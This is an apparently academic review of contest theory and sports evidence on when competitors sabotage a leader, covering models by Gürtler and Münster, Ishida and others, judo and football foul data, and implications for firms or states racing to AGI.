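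Persistence, the chance that an unused means of attack survives each step, makes a large difference in the small race too. With two steps left for the leader, three for the laggard and a cost of 0.15, waiting beats striking at once only if persistence is at least 79%. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. A laggard that expects this has a reason to attack sooner.

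If the leader can repair the damage, the laggard has more reason to wait, because the leader may recover from an early attack before the race ends. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet disabled about a fifth of the centrifuges at Natanz and that Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months. Repair also makes a late attack less valuable, unless the laggard can finish before the leader recovers. But it reduces the value of an early slowdown most, because the advantage of slowing the leader early is that the effect lasts for the rest of the race.

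Retaliation reduces the gain from any attack. Suppose the leader has one step left and the laggard has two. If the laggard sets the leader back a step and the leader does the same in return, the leader has two steps left and the laggard has three. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 25% to 31%, only because a longer race leaves more room for luck, so an attack that costs more than about 6% of the prize is no longer worthwhile. In laboratory contests that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, subjects do retaliate, and the threat of retaliation deters others from sabotage.

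*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear version of this problem. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the loss from acting itself, π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 10 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 37.5 when π is 80%, and 120 when π is 50%.

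That paper argues that this deterrent is missing from a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the first side to deploy a controllable system would dominate the other completely. If the system escaped control, both sides would suffer the disaster, whether or not the second side had waited to deploy. However, the paper models only the decision of when to deploy an AI system. A leader sabotaged before the finish can still retaliate, so such sabotage is closer to the nuclear case.

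### Few published models

Chowdhury and Gürtler wrote in 2015 that theorists had yet to explore sabotage in dynamic and sequential contests, but they describe a few two-player models in which sabotage is a separate choice, including Kräkel's and Baumol's. In *Innovation and strategic sabotage as a feedback process* (1992), Baumol considers an innovation race in which one firm can sabotage the other's research. Chowdhury and Gürtler say he is concerned with the harm to the rival's profits and to the public, which may lose the benefits of the innovation.

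In a model by Amegashie (2012), two players first spend resources to raise each other's cost of effort and then compete under the lottery rule. This sabotage resembles a slowdown, and it isn't much more useful to the weaker player than to the stronger one. Suppose a unit of effort costs the stronger player 1 and the weaker player 2. Solving the second stage shows that adding 0.1 to the opponent's unit cost is worth 0.014 of the prize to the stronger player and 0.015 to the weaker one. But sabotage always comes before the competition in this model, so it can't show whether a laggard would wait before sabotaging the leader.

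*Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2012) is the closest match. Two employees compete over two periods, and in each period they can work, sabotage or do nothing. Neither knows the other's ability at first, but each sees how productive the other was in the first period. If both worked, their productivity reveals their abilities, and the less able one may then sabotage the other in the second period.

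An example with numbers that fit Ishida's assumptions shows why. An able employee produces 6 by working and 3 by doing nothing, while a less able one produces 3 and 1. Sabotage cancels the other employee's work, but it takes more effort than working and leaves the saboteur no time to work. If the less able employee works against an able rival who also works, he trails by 3 to 6. If he sabotages instead, he trails by only 1 to 3, so he has a better chance of coming out ahead when luck also affects the ranking. Against an equally weak rival who works, their outputs are equal whether he works or sabotages, so he has no reason to make the extra effort.

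Employees in Ishida's model attack late because they need a period to learn whom they face. Each period has its own winner and pay, so no progress carries over and the leader has no finish to approach. The model supports the idea that a laggard attacks when it discovers that it is far behind, whether or not its rival is about to win.

Skaperdas and Grofman (1995), in *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, likewise find that the front-runner of two candidates campaigns less negatively than the opponent. Each candidate in their election model decides only once, so neither can choose between attacking early and attacking late. The best-known work on sabotage over several rounds, Gürtler and Münster's *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (2010), uses three competitors. It finds that a leader who can still be caught attracts more sabotage in the final round.

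Models that follow two rivals step by step usually give the laggard choices other than sabotage. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), two competitors watch each other's progress and decide at every moment whether to drop out for good, continue safely or take a risk. Their choices depend only on the gap between them, and how they use risk depends on how the risky option's return compares with the safe option's. A laggard with a promising gamble may not need to attack the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states on the way to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and lets each of them race or pause. Neither can interfere with the other, so the model can't be used to study when a laggard should attack.

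## Who is attacked when there are three or more competitors?

A saboteur usually gains most by attacking the rival most likely to win, as long as an attack can still stop it. In the best-known model with more than one round, attacks concentrate on a leader that is one or two steps ahead, and nobody attacks one that is three steps ahead. Competitors that foresee this may avoid taking the lead until the last round. But saboteurs can also target a weak competitor, and the strongest competitor can be a saboteur.

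### Why saboteurs aim at the strongest rival

Suppose A must beat both B and C to win a single prize. For a given performance, A has a 40% chance of beating B, the stronger rival, and an 80% chance of beating C, so it beats both 32% of the time. An attack that adds ten percentage points to A's chance against B raises its chance of winning the prize to 40%. The same improvement against C raises it only to 36%, because A would still have only a 40% chance of beating B.

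Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proves that the stronger rival is the better target under most common assumptions about luck. In his model, three or more competitors choose their work and their sabotage at the same time, and each attack destroys some of the victim's output. If one competitor had a better chance of winning than another, a third could improve its own chance by shifting some of its sabotage from the weaker to the stronger, without increasing the total. Such shifts stop helping only when all chances are equal, so four competitors of quite different ability would each win a quarter of the time.

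This complete levelling happens only if the competitors are not too unequal. In one of Münster's examples, the weaker competitors have higher costs for both work and sabotage. A strong competitor facing two weaker ones loses its whole advantage only if their costs are at most 1.6 times its own. The limit under his formula is 1.98 with nine weaker competitors, and it never reaches 2. Beyond the limit, the weaker competitors attack only the strong one, which still wins more often than they do.

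Ability can even be a disadvantage. In a contest with two strong competitors and a weak one, the weak one's costs might be twice as high for the same effort. Each strong competitor then does twice as much work and sabotage as the weak one, and its total costs are twice as high, but it wins only a third of the time. Münster concludes that the most able competitors may prefer not to enter such a contest.

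Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also finds that more able people attract more attacks and that the most able may not have the best chance of promotion. In Chen's model, each further attack on the same victim does less damage. As a result, competitors' chances of promotion do not even out, and the person with the highest expected output does not always attract the most sabotage. Münster finds that if two competitors behave alike, rivals direct more sabotage at the one that is easier to damage. Still, Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude from the wider literature that saboteurs mostly target the most able player.

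### What a lead is worth in the last round

These models have only one round, so nobody can become a target by pulling ahead. Gürtler and Münster add a second round. Three players compete for a prize V. In each round, a player can work, which moves it forward one step and costs nothing. It can also set one rival, but not both, back a step at a cost k. Everyone sees the positions between the rounds. Whoever is ahead after the second round wins, and a random draw settles any tie.

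This model requires the cost of sabotage, k, to be less than one eighteenth of the prize, V. The table uses a prize of 180 and a cost of 9, and shows what each player can expect in the final round, depending on how far the other two are behind the leader when the round starts. All three players work in that round, because working is free and can no longer make anyone a target.

| Steps behind the leader (second, third) | Average attacks on the leader | Leader's payoff | Second's payoff | Third's payoff |
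|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 0, 1 | 1.5 | 36 | 36 | 81 |
| 0, 2 or more | 1 | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 1, 3 or more | 0.1 | 171 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 81 | 36 | 36 |
| 2, 3 or more | 0 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or more, 3 or more | 0 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

A leader one step ahead of two tied rivals is certain to lose, because both rivals attack it and leave it a step behind them. The leader could set one of them back, but the other would still win. Each rival attacks even though the other does too, because a single attack would only produce a three-way tie, worth 60 to each player. A second attack eliminates the leader and makes the contest worth 90 to each rival, a gain of 30 for an attack that costs 9.

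With a lead of two steps, the same two attacks only bring the leader level with its rivals. The leader then sets back one rival, ties with the other and wins half the time. With a lead of three steps, even two attacks can't bring the leader level, so neither rival attacks it. Sabotage is therefore heaviest against a leader whose lead is small enough for attacks to erase.

The attack on a two-step lead is less certain than the table suggests. A single attack achieves nothing against such a lead, so if one rival doesn't attack, the other shouldn't either. Gürtler and Münster acknowledge that this gives a second equilibrium, in which nobody attacks and the leader gets the full 180. They set it aside because the two rivals could both gain by agreeing to attack. That seems reasonable for colleagues who share an office, but less so for rivals that don't trust each other or can't talk.

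The safety of a lead also depends on how many rivals can still win. If the third player is too far back to win, a one-step lead is worth 171 instead of nothing. The leader then attacks its only serious rival 90% of the time, while that rival attacks 10% of the time. A two-step lead over the second player is completely safe if the third is further behind. Bringing the leader down would take two attacks, and the third player would gain nothing by attacking because only the second could win the resulting contest.

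When two players are tied for the lead and the third is one step behind, the third is, surprisingly, the most likely to win. The leaders attack each other, so each falls back a step, and the third player sets one of them back another step. The third player is then tied with the other leader and wins half the time, while each of the original leaders wins a quarter of the time.

### Why nobody wants to lead early

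If all three players start the first round level and do nothing, they enter the final round level, each with an expected payoff of 51. A player that acts while the others do nothing can expect less. If it only works, it becomes the sole leader by one step and its expected payoff is 0. If it only attacks a rival, its expected payoff is 27, and if it does both, 42. So there is an equilibrium in which all three players do nothing in the first round, even though work is free.

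In the final round, each player then works, makes one attack and suffers one. They all finish where they started, each having spent 9. Without sabotage, each would have moved forward two steps.

Gürtler and Münster extend this result to any larger number of players and rounds. Players can choose any level of effort, and luck plays some part in the outcome. As long as no player can build a lead too large for the others to overcome, attacks in the last round equalise everyone's chances, as in Münster's one-round contest. An early lead then brings no benefit, so nobody works or attacks before the last round.

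Of the published models, this one most clearly supports the idea that sabotage comes at the end of a contest. But its contest ends on a fixed date, and someone wins even if nobody has made any progress. In a race to a milestone, nobody wins until someone reaches it, so three competitors that all waited for the others would wait forever. The model makes it plausible that a narrow lead is dangerous late in a contest, but it is weaker evidence that real competitors would stop working to avoid one.

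The prediction that players do nothing also depends on what they expect from each other. In another equilibrium, all three work in the first round. A player that held back would fall a step behind two joint leaders. That position is worth 81, as in the table, only if the joint leaders attack each other. If one of them splits its attacks between the other leader and the laggard, the laggard can expect only 36, and holding back is no longer worthwhile. Gürtler and Münster consider this equilibrium less plausible because they think players naturally attack whoever is ahead. This is a judgement about behaviour, since both outcomes are equilibria of the model.

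A player that has moved ahead may even want to give up its progress. In the table, a leader one step ahead of two tied rivals could expect 51 instead of nothing if it gave up that step before the final round. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the same two economists showed in 2013 that a player may, in special circumstances, rationally sabotage itself.

### When the result fails

Players hold back in the early rounds only if the sole prize goes to the winner. Gürtler and Münster contrast this with the dismissal contests favoured by Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, in which the worst performers lose their jobs. A player in such a contest only has to avoid coming last, so may do better to attack someone who is already struggling.

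*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) supports this with a model of three contestants and separate prizes for first, second and third place. If the second prize is no larger than the third, contestants attack the stronger of their two opponents. If the second prize is as large as the first, they attack the weaker one, given a common assumption about luck. A leader is therefore at less risk of sabotage when the second prize is close to the first.

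There must also be at least three players. With only two, each is the other's only possible target, so holding back offers no protection, and both players work and sabotage in both rounds.

For the players to keep waiting, it must also be impossible to build a safe lead in the early rounds. If one round of work moved a player forward three steps, a player that worked while the others waited would be certain to win, so the players would stop waiting. AI research that speeds itself up might allow such a jump. Effective sabotage that takes few resources makes a safe lead harder to build, so players are more likely to keep waiting.

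Finally, everyone has to see the ranking before the last round. If they can't, they don't know whom to attack, so early work becomes worthwhile again. This gives a leader a reason to hide its progress.

### Removing a laggard early

Early in the race, the leaders can sabotage the laggard instead. Suppose two players start the first round level and the third starts one step behind. If they reached the final round in these positions, the laggard could expect 81 and each joint leader only 36, as in the table. The joint leaders therefore have a strong reason to eliminate the laggard first.

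In Gürtler and Münster's equilibrium, all three players work in the first round. With a prize of 180 and a cost of 9, each joint leader attacks the laggard about 90% of the time, and the joint leaders never attack each other. The laggard attacks each of them about 8% of the time. On average, the laggard loses 1.8 steps to sabotage, and each joint leader loses less than a tenth of a step.

One attack is usually enough to eliminate the laggard, so each joint leader would rather leave the attack to the other. But if only one of them attacks, the laggard can save itself by setting back a joint leader in the same round, which would give all three players an equal chance in the final round. The second attack protects against this, which is why both leaders attack so often.

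Under these strategies, the laggard is out of the contest about 96% of the time before the final round begins. Its expected payoff is less than 1, compared with about 72 for each joint leader. The same starting positions would favour the laggard if nobody could attack until the final round.

So two leading competitors who sabotage a smaller one early on may still be rivals. They might be forcing it out of the race before turning on each other. Gürtler and Münster could not derive this second result in their more general model, because the mathematics becomes intractable once some players drop out. The result shows that this can happen, but we don't know how common it would be.

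### A third competitor in a race to the finish

We can add a second laggard to the small race from the previous section. The leader has one step left, each laggard has two, and all three are equally likely to take the next step. Each laggard can set the leader back one step, but only before the next step is taken, and both must decide at the same time.

| Laggards that attack | Leader's chance of winning | Each laggard's chance of winning |
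|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 19% |
| One | 33% | 33% |
| Both | 16% | 42% |

If only one of the two laggards attacks, each one's chance of winning rises by about 15 percentage points, though only one has spent resources on the attack. If the attacker were the only laggard in the race, in the same position, it would gain 25 points. A laggard that attacks when the other is already attacking gains about 9 points.

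A leader chased by two laggards is therefore safer from expensive attacks. If attacking costs 20% of the prize, a lone laggard would do it, but neither of two laggards would. If it costs 5%, both attack, and the leader's chance of winning falls to 16%, compared with 50% after an attack by a lone laggard. At costs in between, each laggard would rather the other attacked. At a cost of 10%, each attacks 78% of the time in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, so the leader escapes attack in about one race in twenty.

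A laggard would gain about 4 percentage points by attacking the other laggard, a quarter of what it gains by attacking the leader. So the leader is still the natural target in this race, and the main question is who bears the burden of attacking it.

Each attacker's share of the benefit from sabotage shrinks as the field grows. Münster notes that sabotage helps everyone except its victim, and that with many competitors there may be no sabotage at all, especially if even a small attack takes substantial resources. This applies to attacks that take a lot of resources relative to the prize. If sabotage takes few resources, having more trailing competitors means more attackers.

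### Sabotage before the rivals meet

In an elimination tournament, competitors meet in pairs and only the winners go on. Each has just one current opponent but may still have a choice of target. A semi-finalist, for example, has a reason to interfere in the other semi-final because it cares whom it will meet in the final.

*Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models sabotage in a knockout contest among four players who value the prize differently. Each match is an all-pay auction. Before the semi-finals, each player can spend effort to help the weaker player in the other match, which in the model has the same effect as directly sabotaging the stronger one. The paper's example of such indirect sabotage comes from the 2004 American presidential campaign, when some regular Republican donors also gave money to Ralph Nader, an independent candidate who could draw votes away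 from the Democrat, John Kerry.

Suppose players 1, 2, 3 and 4 value the prize at 40, 30, 20 and 10 respectively. Player 1 meets player 3 in one semi-final, and player 2 meets player 4 in the other. In the final, the player who values the prize more can expect to gain roughly the difference between the two valuations, and the other almost nothing. Player 1 can therefore expect to gain about 10 from a final against player 2, but about 30 against player 4.

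In equilibrium, only the first player sabotages anyone. It spends 2.5 on helping the fourth player, who then beats the second 71% of the time. This raises the first player's expected payoff from 10 to about 14.6, although it now loses its own semi-final about 15% of the time. The third player fights harder in that semi-final because it also wants to meet the fourth in the final.

The favourite is the saboteur here because it has the most to gain from facing a weaker opponent in the final. A laggard gains little from choosing its next opponent if it will probably lose to either possible opponent.

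Sabotage depends heavily on the draw. If the first and second players meet in a semi-final, nobody sabotages, because an easier opponent in the final would be worth as much to the second player as to the first. The second would therefore compete harder in the semi-final, and the first would gain nothing overall. Amegashie and Runkel could not derive the full equilibrium for the remaining draw, in which the first player meets the fourth. They do show that, if all four valuations differ, any equilibrium without randomising would have to involve sabotage by someone other than the favourite.

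Being able to sabotage is not always an advantage in an elimination tournament. *Nice guys don't always finish last* (Klunover, 2020) models a tournament with four players, two who can sabotage their current opponent and two who never do so on principle. Each semi-final pairs one of each type. In an example with a prize of 80, one of the two players who never sabotage wins the tournament 53% of the time.

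This happens because sabotage doesn't improve anyone's chances in the final. The opponent makes up for the damage by working harder, so each finalist still wins half the time, and the saboteur has used up resources on the attack. Reaching the final is therefore worth slightly more to a player who won't sabotage, so that player tries harder in the semi-final. The result assumes that opponents can always work harder in response, which a victim with no time to recover could not do.

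## Do leaders attract more sabotage in practice?

Stronger competitors attract more sabotage, both in professional sport and in laboratory experiments. It is less clear whether being ahead attracts sabotage by itself. In European football, both leading and trailing teams foul most when the score is close. There is very little evidence on whether attacks increase as the leader approaches victory, and most of it comes from matches that end at a fixed time.

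These questions are easy to confuse, but they differ because a strong team can be losing. Most studies answer only one of them. Nearly all the field evidence comes from sport, because saboteurs elsewhere hide what they do. Chowdhury and Gürtler name one exception, a survey of Australian employees by Drago and Garvey (1998), which found that people helped their colleagues less when pay depended on relative performance. Withholding help is a mild form of sabotage, and the result doesn't show whether the best employees got the least help.

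### Do abler competitors attract more attacks?

In judo, a perfectly executed throw, called an ippon, wins the fight at once. A fighter who stops an attack illegally, for instance by bending back the opponent's finger to break his grip, gets a penalty called a shido. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) counts these penalties as sabotage because the offence obstructs the opponent without earning the offender a score. The study covers all 1,422 fights at the World Championships of 2007 and 2009. Between the two championships, the sport's federation changed the rules so that a fighter's first penalty brought only a warning instead of giving the opponent a small score.

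| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no penalty in a fight | 66% | 42% |
| Average penalties per fighter in a fight | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time of a fighter's first penalty | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights decided by penalties | 11% | 17% |

Penalties had been falling before 2009, so a general trend doesn't explain the increase. Fighters sabotaged more when it became cheaper.

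Fighters at the two championships collected more penalties when their opponents ranked higher and when they ranked lower themselves. The opponent's rank had nearly three times as much effect as the fighter's own. Facing the highest-ranked opponent in a weight class instead of the lowest-ranked had about 70% of the effect of making the first offence free. A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that this change of opponent would have raised a fighter's chance of at least one penalty in 2007 from about 25% to about 40%.

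Part of this pattern could arise without any intention to sabotage. Referees also penalize fighters for avoiding combat, and a fighter who faces a much better opponent may look passive because he can't mount an attack. In addition, a judo fighter has only one opponent at a time, so although the study shows that people foul a strong opponent more than a weak one, it can't show whom they would attack if they could choose between several.

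Weaker football teams also foul more. Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, studied 765 matches in Germany's top division between 2005 and 2008, and used betting odds to measure how unequal the two teams were. They measured sabotage by each team's share of the fouls, and productive effort by its share of the successful tackles. Favourites relied more on tackles and underdogs more on fouls. In the journal article that followed, Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013) explain this with a model in which productive effort achieves more for the favourite. If teams have to trade productive effort against sabotage, the underdog has more reason to foul.

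However, a weaker team probably spends more of the match without the ball, and players mostly foul when trying to win it back. An underdog could therefore commit more fouls even if nobody fouled on purpose.

*Dirty Air, Dirty Play* (Grund and Hirsch, 2026) deals with part of this problem by following the same players from match to match. It combines player records from Germany's top division from 2009 to 2024 with hourly measurements of air pollution near each stadium. An extra 10 micrograms of the finest particles per cubic metre of air raises the number of fouls by 0.9%, mostly because players on weaker teams commit more. Grund and Hirsch argue that pollution impairs weaker players more than stronger ones, which widens the gap between the teams and gives the underdog more reason to sabotage.

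This effect is small, and dirty air may simply slow players' reactions, so that they mistime more tackles. If so, some of the fouls in every football study are accidents, and weaker players probably commit more of them.

In the laboratory, subjects choose sabotage explicitly, so it can't be confused with an accident. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, had subjects compete in pairs at a task that took real work. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the better performers suffered more sabotage. In one version the same two subjects met repeatedly, and in another each subject kept getting new opponents. Subjects in fixed pairs sabotaged less often but did more of it each time, and they used it far less effectively. The less able subjects performed worse in fixed pairs, as we would expect if they learned that they were outmatched and became discouraged.

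Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2011) found that people will sabotage each other for status even when they have no money to gain. According to Balafoutas and colleagues, the less competent subjects in that experiment were much more likely to sabotage others. Chowdhury and Gürtler count an experiment by Harbring, Irlenbusch, Kräkel and Selten (2007) among the many that confirm that people sabotage in contests.

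A competitor may also suffer more sabotage because its opponents sabotage more in general. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Dato and Nieken (2014) in which men sabotaged more than women did. In contests between a man and a woman, the woman therefore suffered more sabotage, whether or not she was the greater threat. Strong competitors could likewise suffer more sabotage if their opponents are mostly weak and weak competitors sabotage everyone more. The judo study accounts for this by estimating the effects of both fighters' ranks together.

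The best way to test whether apparent strength attracts attacks would be to vary it at random. Nobody can do this with athletes, but a researcher has done something similar with bowerbirds. Male bowerbirds build decorated bowers to attract females, and they often destroy those of other males. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a study by Madden (2001) in which males did more damage to bowers that had been artificially decorated with unusually many berries, which made the owner look more successful without making him stronger.

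### Does being ahead attract attacks?

A team's lead can change within minutes while its ability stays nearly the same. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* (2023) tracks the score in European football matches, controlling for the difference in the teams' strength. Yellow cards, which caution players for serious fouls and other misconduct, are most frequent when one team leads by a single goal. Both winning and losing teams commit fewer fouls as the margin grows.

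Two theoretical results from the earlier sections fit this pattern. Harris and Vickers found that both sides try harder when a race is close, and in Gürtler and Münster's model, rivals attack a lead only if they can still erase it. But the football result doesn't show that the leader is the main victim, because the leader also fouls more in a close match.

Weaker teams committed more fouls in this study as well, but among teams losing badly, favourites increased their unsporting behaviour more than underdogs did. A strong team that is three goals down may still believe it can recover, whereas a weak one has probably given up. Frustration would produce the same behaviour, though, and counts of fouls and cards don't show which explanation is right.

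Red cards, which send a player off, did not vary with the score or the gap in strength between the teams. Close matches produce more ordinary fouls, but they don't seem to produce more of the most serious ones. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to firms or states, where severe sabotage matters most.

Yellow cards are an imperfect measure of sabotage because referees also show them to players who argue. Kempa and Rusch (2024), in *Misconduct and Leader Behaviour in Contests*, count the cards for arguing separately. They find that players argue more when their team is losing, but sabotage is more likely while the outcome is still open. A study that counted every yellow card could therefore mistake a losing team's complaints for attacks on the leader. Kempa and Rusch also find that every kind of misconduct lowers a team's chance of success, so the fouls may not help the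 team that commits them.

Horse racing gives some evidence from contests with many competitors. In a handicap race, the better horses carry extra weight to give the others more chance of winning. Brown and Chowdhury, whose study Chowdhury and Gürtler summarise, used British racing data and defined sabotage as bumping another horse, blocking its path or riding dangerously. Handicaps reduced the best horse's chance of winning but made sabotage more likely. This fits the idea that people sabotage more when more of them have a realistic chance of winning.

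But horses of similar speed run closer together, so some of the extra collisions may be accidental. We also can't tell from the result whether jockeys aim at the horse in front, because it only concerns how much sabotage takes place.

The racing result is hard to reconcile with Grund and Hirsch's conclusion from the literature that larger differences in ability go with more sabotage, especially by underdogs. This may be because an underdog in a two-sided match can attack only the favourite, whereas a horse with no chance of winning in a large field gains nothing by obstructing the best one. If so, the racing evidence is a better guide to a race between several laboratories.

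Leads don't always have the effects theory predicts. In the final rounds of European club competitions, two teams play each other twice, once at each team's ground, and a random draw decides who plays at home first. *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) studied 573 of these pairings between 1955 and 2009. The home team won the first game 53% of the time and lost it 21% of the time, so the team drawn to play at home first usually began the second game with a lead.

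If a lead encouraged the leader or discouraged the trailing team, the team that played at home first should have advanced more often. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach found no evidence of this, and only a negligible tendency for trailing teams to take more risks. But they analysed results rather than fouls. If leaders tried harder but their rivals also fouled them more, the two effects could have cancelled out. The study is therefore not evidence that leaders escape sabotage.

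The same paper cites Malueg and Yates (2010), who found that in tennis, the player who wins the first set does try harder in the second. A possible explanation for the difference is that incentives within a team weaken its response to a lead. Companies and governments are teams too, so they may respond less sharply to falling behind than individual athletes do.

The most direct evidence that leaders attract more sabotage comes from three-person laboratory contests. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that, in an experiment on information policy, players who entered the final round ahead suffered more sabotage than the others.

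Leaders also obstruct their rivals. In another paper called *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied what happened when football leagues increased the reward for winning a match. Teams attacked more but also fouled more, and the number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead became more conservative. A count of every foul in a close match therefore combines the trailing team's attempts to stop the leader with the leader's attempts to protect its advantage.

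### Do attacks increase towards the end?

*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* finds that fouls and yellow cards in football become more frequent as the match goes on. *Consequences of players' dismissal in professional soccer* examines 743 German matches between 1963 and 2004 with at least one red card, and finds that most of the red cards came in the later stages. Both results fit the idea that sabotage increases near the end, but both also have other explanations.

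Tired players foul more by accident, and late fouls also carry a smaller penalty. A team that loses a player in the 10th minute has to play for 80 minutes with ten men, while a team that loses one in the 88th minute is short for only a few. Players may therefore foul late because the penalty is smaller, not because a late foul achieves more. A state that sabotages a rival late in a race doesn't get a smaller penalty, since the rival can still retaliate after the race is over.

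Players do seem to respond to the size of a future penalty. In German football, a player who gets five yellow cards misses the next match. Sonnabend and Deutscher find that a player with four cards is more likely to get the fifth when the next match is more one-sided, so that his absence matters less, or when the match after the ban is more even. This is good evidence that athletes time their misconduct, but the timing seems to depend on how much the ban will matter rather than on how close the opponent is to winning.

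Card records also depend on referees, who can punish the same behaviour more or less strictly. Newsday (2024) reported that referees showed 166 yellow cards in the 36 group matches of the 2024 European Championship, compared with 98 at the same stage of the previous tournament. European football's head of refereeing attributed the rise to stricter action against tactical fouls and arguing. Strictness may also vary within a match. *Objective calls under the spotlight*, a study of major international tournaments, finds that referees add much more time to the second half than to the first, even after accounting for major stoppages. If pressure changes how they keep time, it may also change how readily they punish fouls.

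A football match is also a poor model of a race to a milestone, because it ends after 90 minutes whatever the teams do. Judo is closer, since an ippon can end the fight at any moment. A fighter who illegally breaks a throw may be preventing an immediate defeat, much like a laggard that attacks just before the leader finishes. Balafoutas and colleagues recorded when each score and penalty occurred, to the second, but they relate penalties to the fighters' ranks and not to who was ahead. Their data could probably show whether fighters foul more when they are losing and time is short.

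Among fighters who received a penalty in 2007, the first one came after 139 seconds on average. This is almost exactly what we would expect if penalties came at a steady rate and every fight lasted the full five minutes. But about 60% of fights ended early with an ippon, before many late penalties could happen. The rate of penalties may therefore have risen as fights went on.

When the first penalty stopped putting fighters at a disadvantage, they received it half a minute earlier. More frequent penalties would bring the first one forward anyway, but by the same rough calculation this accounts for only about 11 seconds. The rest may be because fighters lost the reason for waiting described earlier, that a laggard that delays its attack may never have to accept the disadvantage that comes with it. If this also holds outside sport, sabotage that puts the saboteur at little disadvantage should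 appear throughout a race, and only sabotage that puts it at a large disadvantage should be concentrated near the end.

### What fouls can tell us about firms and states

A foul can stop an attack on goal, but it can't take away a goal the other team has already scored. It is therefore closer to a slowdown than to a setback, which is the kind of sabotage a laggard usually does best to save for the last moment. We could learn little from even perfect data on fouls about when a company or government would destroy a rival's completed work.

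Athletes also know the penalty for each offence, and a referee usually imposes it within seconds. The judo rule change shows how strongly sabotage depends on such penalties. *Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests* (2019), the journal version of Kempa and Rusch's study, likewise finds that sanctions deter misconduct. Firms can go to court, but a case may take years and the race may be over by then. States have no referee with comparable authority, so their restraint depends mainly on how the victim might retaliate. Past attacks on weapons programmes are a closer comparison for states than sport is.

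Secrecy could make sabotage either more or less common than it is on a pitch, because a saboteur that expects to stay hidden has less to fear but must spend resources on hiding. Victims can also defend themselves. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2005 survey in which American firms spent between 8% and 24% of their computing budgets on data security. Leading firms may have the best defences and so suffer little damage, even if rivals attack them most. A study of known incidents would then underestimate how attractive leaders are as targets.

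The small stakes in these studies weaken the evidence less than they might seem to. People sabotage one another in the laboratory for very small rewards. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta find that larger rewards led to more fouls, and Kempa and Rusch find that team captains commit more sabotage in important matches. This suggests that the much larger prize in a race between firms or states would increase the temptation to sabotage. But the possible losses from retaliation would also be larger, and could include war.

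Who bears the penalty for sabotage also matters. Balafoutas and colleagues point out that in a team sport, sabotage can benefit the whole team while harming the player who commits it. They chose judo partly because a judoka who fouls bears the penalty alone and gets the whole benefit. An engineer who damaged a competitor's systems might go to prison while the shareholders made the profit, so a firm could find it hard to recruit saboteurs even when sabotage would be profitable. This is less of an obstacle for governments, which can protect their own agents from prosecution at home.

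Kempa and Rusch find that ordinary football players join in series of retaliatory offences but captains do not, even though captains challenge the referee when he punishes their teammates. The people who would order an attack on a rival's programme are perhaps more like captains, since they have time to consider the consequences. Rival states also expect to deal with each other for decades, so laboratory subjects in fixed pairs may be a better comparison than strangers who meet once. Those subjects attacked less often but more heavily, which is a different danger for a leader than frequent minor interference.

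## Does a leader that reveals its progress invite sabotage?

A leader that reveals its progress shows its rivals whom to attack. Theory and a laboratory experiment suggest that people also work harder early in a contest if nobody can see who is ahead. But secrecy prevents a leader from discouraging its rivals with a visible lead, and companies that can't observe each other find it harder to stop a dangerous race. Silence may even lead rivals to attack a competitor that isn't ahead.

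### Hiding ability by doing less

In Ishida's model, described earlier, two employees compete over two periods, and the less able one may turn to sabotage once he sees that his rival is much better. An able employee can avoid sabotage by holding back in the first period. Ishida assumes that an able employee who does nothing produces as much as a less able one who works, so nobody can tell them apart.

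In the earlier example, an able employee produces 6 by working and 3 by doing nothing, while a less able one produces 3 and 1. Suppose working reduces an employee's own payoff by 1 and sabotaging his rival reduces it by 1.15. Luck also affects the ranking, so an employee wins 60% of the time if he produces 2 more than his rival, 64% if he produces 3 more, and 72% if he produces 5 more.

Suppose a less able employee in the second period knows that his rival is able and working. He wins 28% of the time by doing nothing, 36% by working and 40% by sabotaging. Working beats doing nothing only if the prize is at least 12.5, but sabotage beats working at any prize above 3.75, so no prize will make him work. Ishida shows that, under fairly plausible conditions, no pay scheme can make every pair of employees work in the second period once everyone has worked in the first.

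Ishida offers employers two remedies, which he calls fast track and late selection. The table shows prizes that would work in the example if one employee in five is able.

| Scheme | First prize | Second prize | Able employee | Less able employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast track | 11 | 9 | Works in both periods | Works only in the first |
| Late selection | 10 | 15 | Works only in the second | Works in both periods |

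Fast track puts more of the money into the first period. Everyone works then, and their abilities become clear, but the second prize is too small to make sabotage worthwhile. Sabotaging an able rival would raise the less able employee's expected winnings by 1.08, less than the sabotage costs. The drawback is that working isn't worthwhile for him either.

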